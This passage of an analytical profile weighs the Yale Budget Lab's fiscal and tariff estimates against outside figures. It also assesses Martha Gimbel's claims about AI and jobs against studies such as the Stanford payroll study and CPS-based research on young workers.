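| Conventional cost, with interest | $2.68 trillion | $2.97 trillion |
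| Added cost from economic feedback | $0.86 trillion | $0.43 trillion |
| Dynamic cost | $3.54 trillion | $3.40 trillion |
| Effect on GDP in 2034 | −0.1% | +0.4% |

The Lab's conventional cost estimate for the bill was below CBO's, which would be odd if the Lab simply wanted to make the bill look expensive. Its total was also close to CBO's. But it expected about twice as much damage from economic feedback, and its GDP estimate was the lowest in the comparison.

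The gap was wider for the final law. CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* reports that the Lab estimated economic feedback would add $1.6 trillion to the law's cost, compared with CBO's estimate of $125 billion. CBO expected the law to raise output by an average of 0.7 percent, while the Lab expected it to reduce output by 0.2 percent. The Hill cites an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that also projected a smaller economy, with GDP 0.3 percent lower after ten years. Trump's CEA claimed that feedback would instead reduce the law's cost by $2.1 trillion, an estimate CRFB called far outside the mainstream.

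The Lab's estimate that its example family would pay $1,100 more a year on its mortgage is high, and people who quote it should say so. CBO expected the final law to raise ten-year Treasury yields by 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points. If mortgage rates rose by the same amount, the family would pay about $400 more a year. This difference doesn't prove the Lab wrong, since nobody can observe what interest rates would have been without the law.

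The tariff estimates are easier to check against events. On *Morning Joe*, Bessent said that foreign manufacturers and retailers were absorbing some of the cost. Gopinath and Neiman (2026), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, found that almost all of it passed through to US import prices, so foreign sellers absorbed very little. *Americans Are Paying About 90% of the Cost of Trump's Tariffs* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) reports that the Kiel Institute put the American share at 96 percent and that CBO expected 95 percent. American retailers could have absorbed part of that share, but the evidence supports the Lab's view that Americans would pay.

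The Lab was less accurate about the size of the tariffs. In August 2025 it put the average rate at 18.3 percent, the highest since 1934. Oman Observer's *Why haven’t Trump’s tariffs had a bigger impact?* reports that Gopinath and Neiman, working from tariff revenue, put the rate importers paid at 14.1 percent at the end of September. Exemptions, shipping delays and evasion reduced the rate paid. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, made the same point about a later Lab figure of 17.9 percent, which assumes that companies pay the official rates. The $2,400 estimate of household cost was therefore probably too high for 2025. York and Durante of the Tax Foundation record that the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs in February 2026, so the estimate's longer-run accuracy can no longer be tested.

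In both cases, the Lab's estimates made a Republican policy look worse than the outside figures did. This could reflect bias or ordinary modeling choices, such as using published tariff rates. Similar checks of its estimates for Democratic proposals, such as the nearly $1 trillion from IRS funding, would help distinguish between these explanations.

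## What does she say about AI and jobs, and how well does the evidence support it?

Reporters often ask Gimbel to interpret labor data, and since late 2025 many of their questions have been about AI. In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal interviewed her alongside the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek, as MIT's *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026) notes. She has held much the same position throughout, that AI has not yet disrupted the labor market as a whole but could. Because this claim is about national totals, it depends heavily on official statistics.

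### The case for official statistics

The government shutdown in autumn 2025 interrupted those statistics. Groshen (2026), a former BLS commissioner, told data users that all collection, processing and publication had stopped, and that a staff shortage slowed the recovery. BLS published some figures late and never published others, including the unemployment rate for October 2025. CPS interviewers ask people about their work in one particular week, so a missed month is hard to reconstruct. In an episode of the economics podcast Macro Musings (2025) recorded on November 19 and released on December 15, Gimbel discussed the consequences of losing two months of labor data.

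Job sites and payroll companies have plenty of data, but Erika McEntarfer, who ran BLS until August 2025, said on a podcast from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that private data are a great complement to the agencies' work and cannot replace it. Gimbel's experience supports this view. She considers helping BLS get money useful work for CEA, and she learned from the autofill episode at Indeed how easily company data can mislead.

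Payroll companies also need official counts, because they have data only on their own clients and can't otherwise tell how those clients differ from other employers. Groshen noted that many private economic models use BLS's quarterly census of jobs as their benchmark. For their Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared records from the payroll company ADP with government data and found that the ADP sample had too many workers in manufacturing and in AI-exposed occupations.

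Official surveys have gaps too. The CPS is too small to track young workers in exposed occupations very precisely, which is why the Stanford group used ADP data.

### The October 2025 study

On October 1, 2025, the Budget Lab released *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, which Gimbel wrote with Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The four explained it for general readers in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. They used CPS data to examine whether the labor market had changed unusually in the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

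They first measured how fast the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, was moving away from its starting point. The measure resembles the dissimilarity index in Gimbel's Indeed research. They then measured the same thing for the periods after computers and the internet arrived.

The mix had changed slightly faster in the ChatGPT period than in the earlier ones, but the faster change began before ChatGPT came out, which is a good reason not to attribute the whole difference to AI. An earlier cause, such as the pandemic, may still have started the change and AI may have later helped to sustain it.

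The other tests used AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In this study, the most exposed occupations were those with the largest share of tasks on which ChatGPT could save significant time. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in those occupations should have fallen, and more of the unemployed should have come from them. Neither happened. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that the study found no discernible disruption to the broader labor market.

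Exposure measures what AI could do, so Gimbel and her co-authors compared it with Anthropic's data on how people were using its Claude chatbot. They found little correlation. Coding dominated the Claude conversations, while many other exposed occupations barely appeared. This helps explain why exposed jobs had not disappeared, although one company's chatbot is an imperfect guide to AI use in general.

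The authors acknowledged that their approach might miss a small fire on the stove, but wrote that it would "clearly detect if the house was burning down." They also said the results were consistent with evidence that AI was contributing to unemployment among people early in their careers.

Their comparison with older technologies is more debatable. Computers took decades to change work, partly because companies had to buy machines and reorganize around them. Companies using AI still have to reorganize, but anyone with an internet connection can try a new model on the day it comes out. The authors acknowledged this difference but answered that privacy, liability and regulation still slow companies down. If those obstacles matter less than they did for computers, the historical pace will be a poor guide to how quickly AI changes work.

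### From "speculative" to the October 2026 update

The Lab has repeated the analysis with newer data. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in February that the Lab still found stability, and that people who had lost jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer than before. Gimbel and her coauthors called anxiety about AI's effects on the current labor market "largely speculative," but Charter, which interviewed her around the same time, noted that they also cautioned that they could not predict the future.

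The most recent update is from October 14, 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival. EconoTimes names no authors for the analysis, so it is safer to treat this as the Lab's finding than as a statement by Gimbel.

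Her own comments have been a little less guarded than the reports. In a February 2026 NPR interview, which the Illinois station WGLT published as *How long until AI takes your job?*, the host asked what the data showed about AI-related job loss. "That there really isn't any," she replied, "certainly at the macroeconomic level." The macroeconomic claim has good support, but her data can't establish that there is no job loss at all, because a real effect can be too small to show up in a national total.

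In a television interview in March 2026, she applied the same approach to a single jobs report. Employers had unexpectedly cut 92,000 jobs in February, and about half of the losses were in goods-producing industries such as manufacturing and construction, which account for only 16 percent of employment. She thought tariffs and a generally weaker economy were a more likely cause than AI.

That is reasonable for half the losses. But another 11,000 were in the information sector, which includes software publishing and employs only about 2 percent of workers. Its share of the losses was about six times its share of employment, compared with three times for goods production. Gimbel's own test is to look for losses in sectors that seem vulnerable to AI. One month's figures aren't conclusive, but by that test the report was less reassuring than she suggested.

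### Why jobs might not follow the technology

Gimbel told NPR that AI's abilities had accelerated over the previous couple of months. But she argues that companies have to reorganize before those abilities affect jobs, and that IT policies, worries about liability and economic conditions determine how quickly they do it. Adoption also depends on what customers want. She said that someone may eventually build a robot that could raise her toddler, but that she won't be using it.

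Surveys from 2026 broadly support her on adoption. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a SIEPR policy brief by McEntarfer, Neale Mahoney and Karsen Wahal, cites a Census Bureau finding that about 20 percent of American firms use AI. More than 40 percent of employed people say they use it at work. Only 5 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

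Many companies nevertheless say that AI is behind their layoffs. Gimbel is skeptical. She told Fortune that a chief executive would rather talk about preparing for the future than admit to having mismanaged the past few years. She has also pointed out that these statements are a biased sample, since a hardware store doesn't issue one when it lets somebody go. Fortune reported that in the first 11 months of 2025, companies attributed 55,000 job cuts to AI, or 4.5 percent of those they announced, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions.

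That share is out of date. SIEPR's brief cites a June 2026 article headlined "AI Overtakes All Other Reasons for Job Cuts." Companies with a motive to exaggerate AI's role may still be telling the truth. The brief suggests that some are cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment, in which case people lose their jobs because of AI even though it isn't doing their work. Layoff announcements also don't include positions that companies merge or never fill, where human resources executives see more of AI's effect.

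Gimbel expects the next real test of AI's effect on jobs to come in a recession. She told Fortune that trade restrictions during the Napoleonic Wars pushed British mill owners to invest in machines that displaced weavers, and that a downturn might push companies toward AI in the same way. She has avoided giving a date. "Any of this can change," she said. Her view of the present is compatible with forecasts of large job losses later. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, November 2026) reported that economists at Goldman Sachs saw no wave of AI layoffs yet but expected displacement to have a larger effect after 2027.

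### The missing young workers

The Stanford payroll study is the most important evidence that national totals miss an effect of AI on jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compared employment with its November 2022 level.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Share of the age group, November 2022 | Change in employment by June 2026 |
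|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% |
| All | 100% | −2% |

For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. Since 89 is 19 percent less than 110, the authors say young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

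The same authors also found no widespread job displacement. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Both findings can be true because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and those in exposed occupations less than 6 percent. An 11 percent fall in the second group removes only about six jobs in every thousand, which growth elsewhere can easily offset.

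The Budget Lab's occupational mix is even less likely to reveal the problem, because it doesn't separate workers by age. If a company stops hiring 23-year-old programmers and keeps more of its 40-year-old ones, the share of programmers can stay the same.

The study found that the gap came from reduced hiring, not from young people leaving or losing exposed jobs more often than before. This affects how to interpret the unemployment figures that seem to support Gimbel most directly. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were causing mass layoffs, the increase should be clearly larger in the most exposed fifth.

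But the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job has no occupation and is missing from both figures. The comparison is good evidence against mass displacement of existing workers, but weak evidence about people looking for their first job. The Lab's own test of exposure among the unemployed has the same limitation.

It is still uncertain how much of the young workers' gap AI caused. In the Stanford study, the gap remains after excluding technology firms or accounting for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also occurs mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

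The result also weakens when they account for education. In their main sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces this gap to 9 points, and also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be part of how AI reduces young workers' employment, since chatbots are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, adds that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

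Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such effect in the CPS. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. This seriously challenges the idea that AI has already shut graduates out of work, but it doesn't contradict the Stanford payroll study outright, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed in the CPS and still widens the gap that the payroll study found.

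Gimbel's claim about the total also needs regular checking. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by only 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed ones.

### Changes inside jobs

Studies like the Lab's count people by occupation, so an economist who hands half her work to AI is still counted as an economist. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that most researchers study occupations or industries because data are available at those levels, although AI affects particular tasks and skills. Measures of jobs' exposure to AI also don't entirely agree with one another.

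Jason Furman, who chaired CEA during Gimbel's first spell there, estimates that about ten people with AI could now handle much of the council's analytical work, for which he had a staff of roughly 35, according to EconoTimes. He did not propose cutting anyone, and he thinks meetings, testimony and persuasion are harder to automate than analysis and writing. Even if AI greatly changed how the council's economists spent their days, an occupational count would not show it until CEA changed its staffing.

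Occupational data can miss large changes in work, but that objection is weaker against a claim about the number of jobs. SIEPR's brief describes a large Danish study that linked workers' AI use to their employers' records. AI had changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. The results may not apply to the United States, but they show that work can change a great deal before employment does. Changes in tasks may therefore give earlier warning than changes in the occupational mix.

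Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, concludes that existing federal data can't yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market. Beech finds that federal surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, and that nobody can connect the answers to what happens to those firms' workers. This gap limits what both Gimbel and her critics can show. Gimbel and her coauthors have asked the major AI companies to release more data on how people and businesses use their products.

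### If the disruption comes

Gimbel still sees reason to act despite the current calm. She told NPR that economists like to say technological change leaves everyone better off in the end, but that the period of disruption can be "really, really hard for people." She is glad to have a higher standard of living than the weavers of the Industrial Revolution, but would not have wanted to be one of them. She asked whether the American safety net was ready for a similar disruption.

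In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Longer benefits would help people who lost their jobs, as the weavers did, but would do much less for the young people in the Stanford study. Unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, and employers are giving too few of them a first job.
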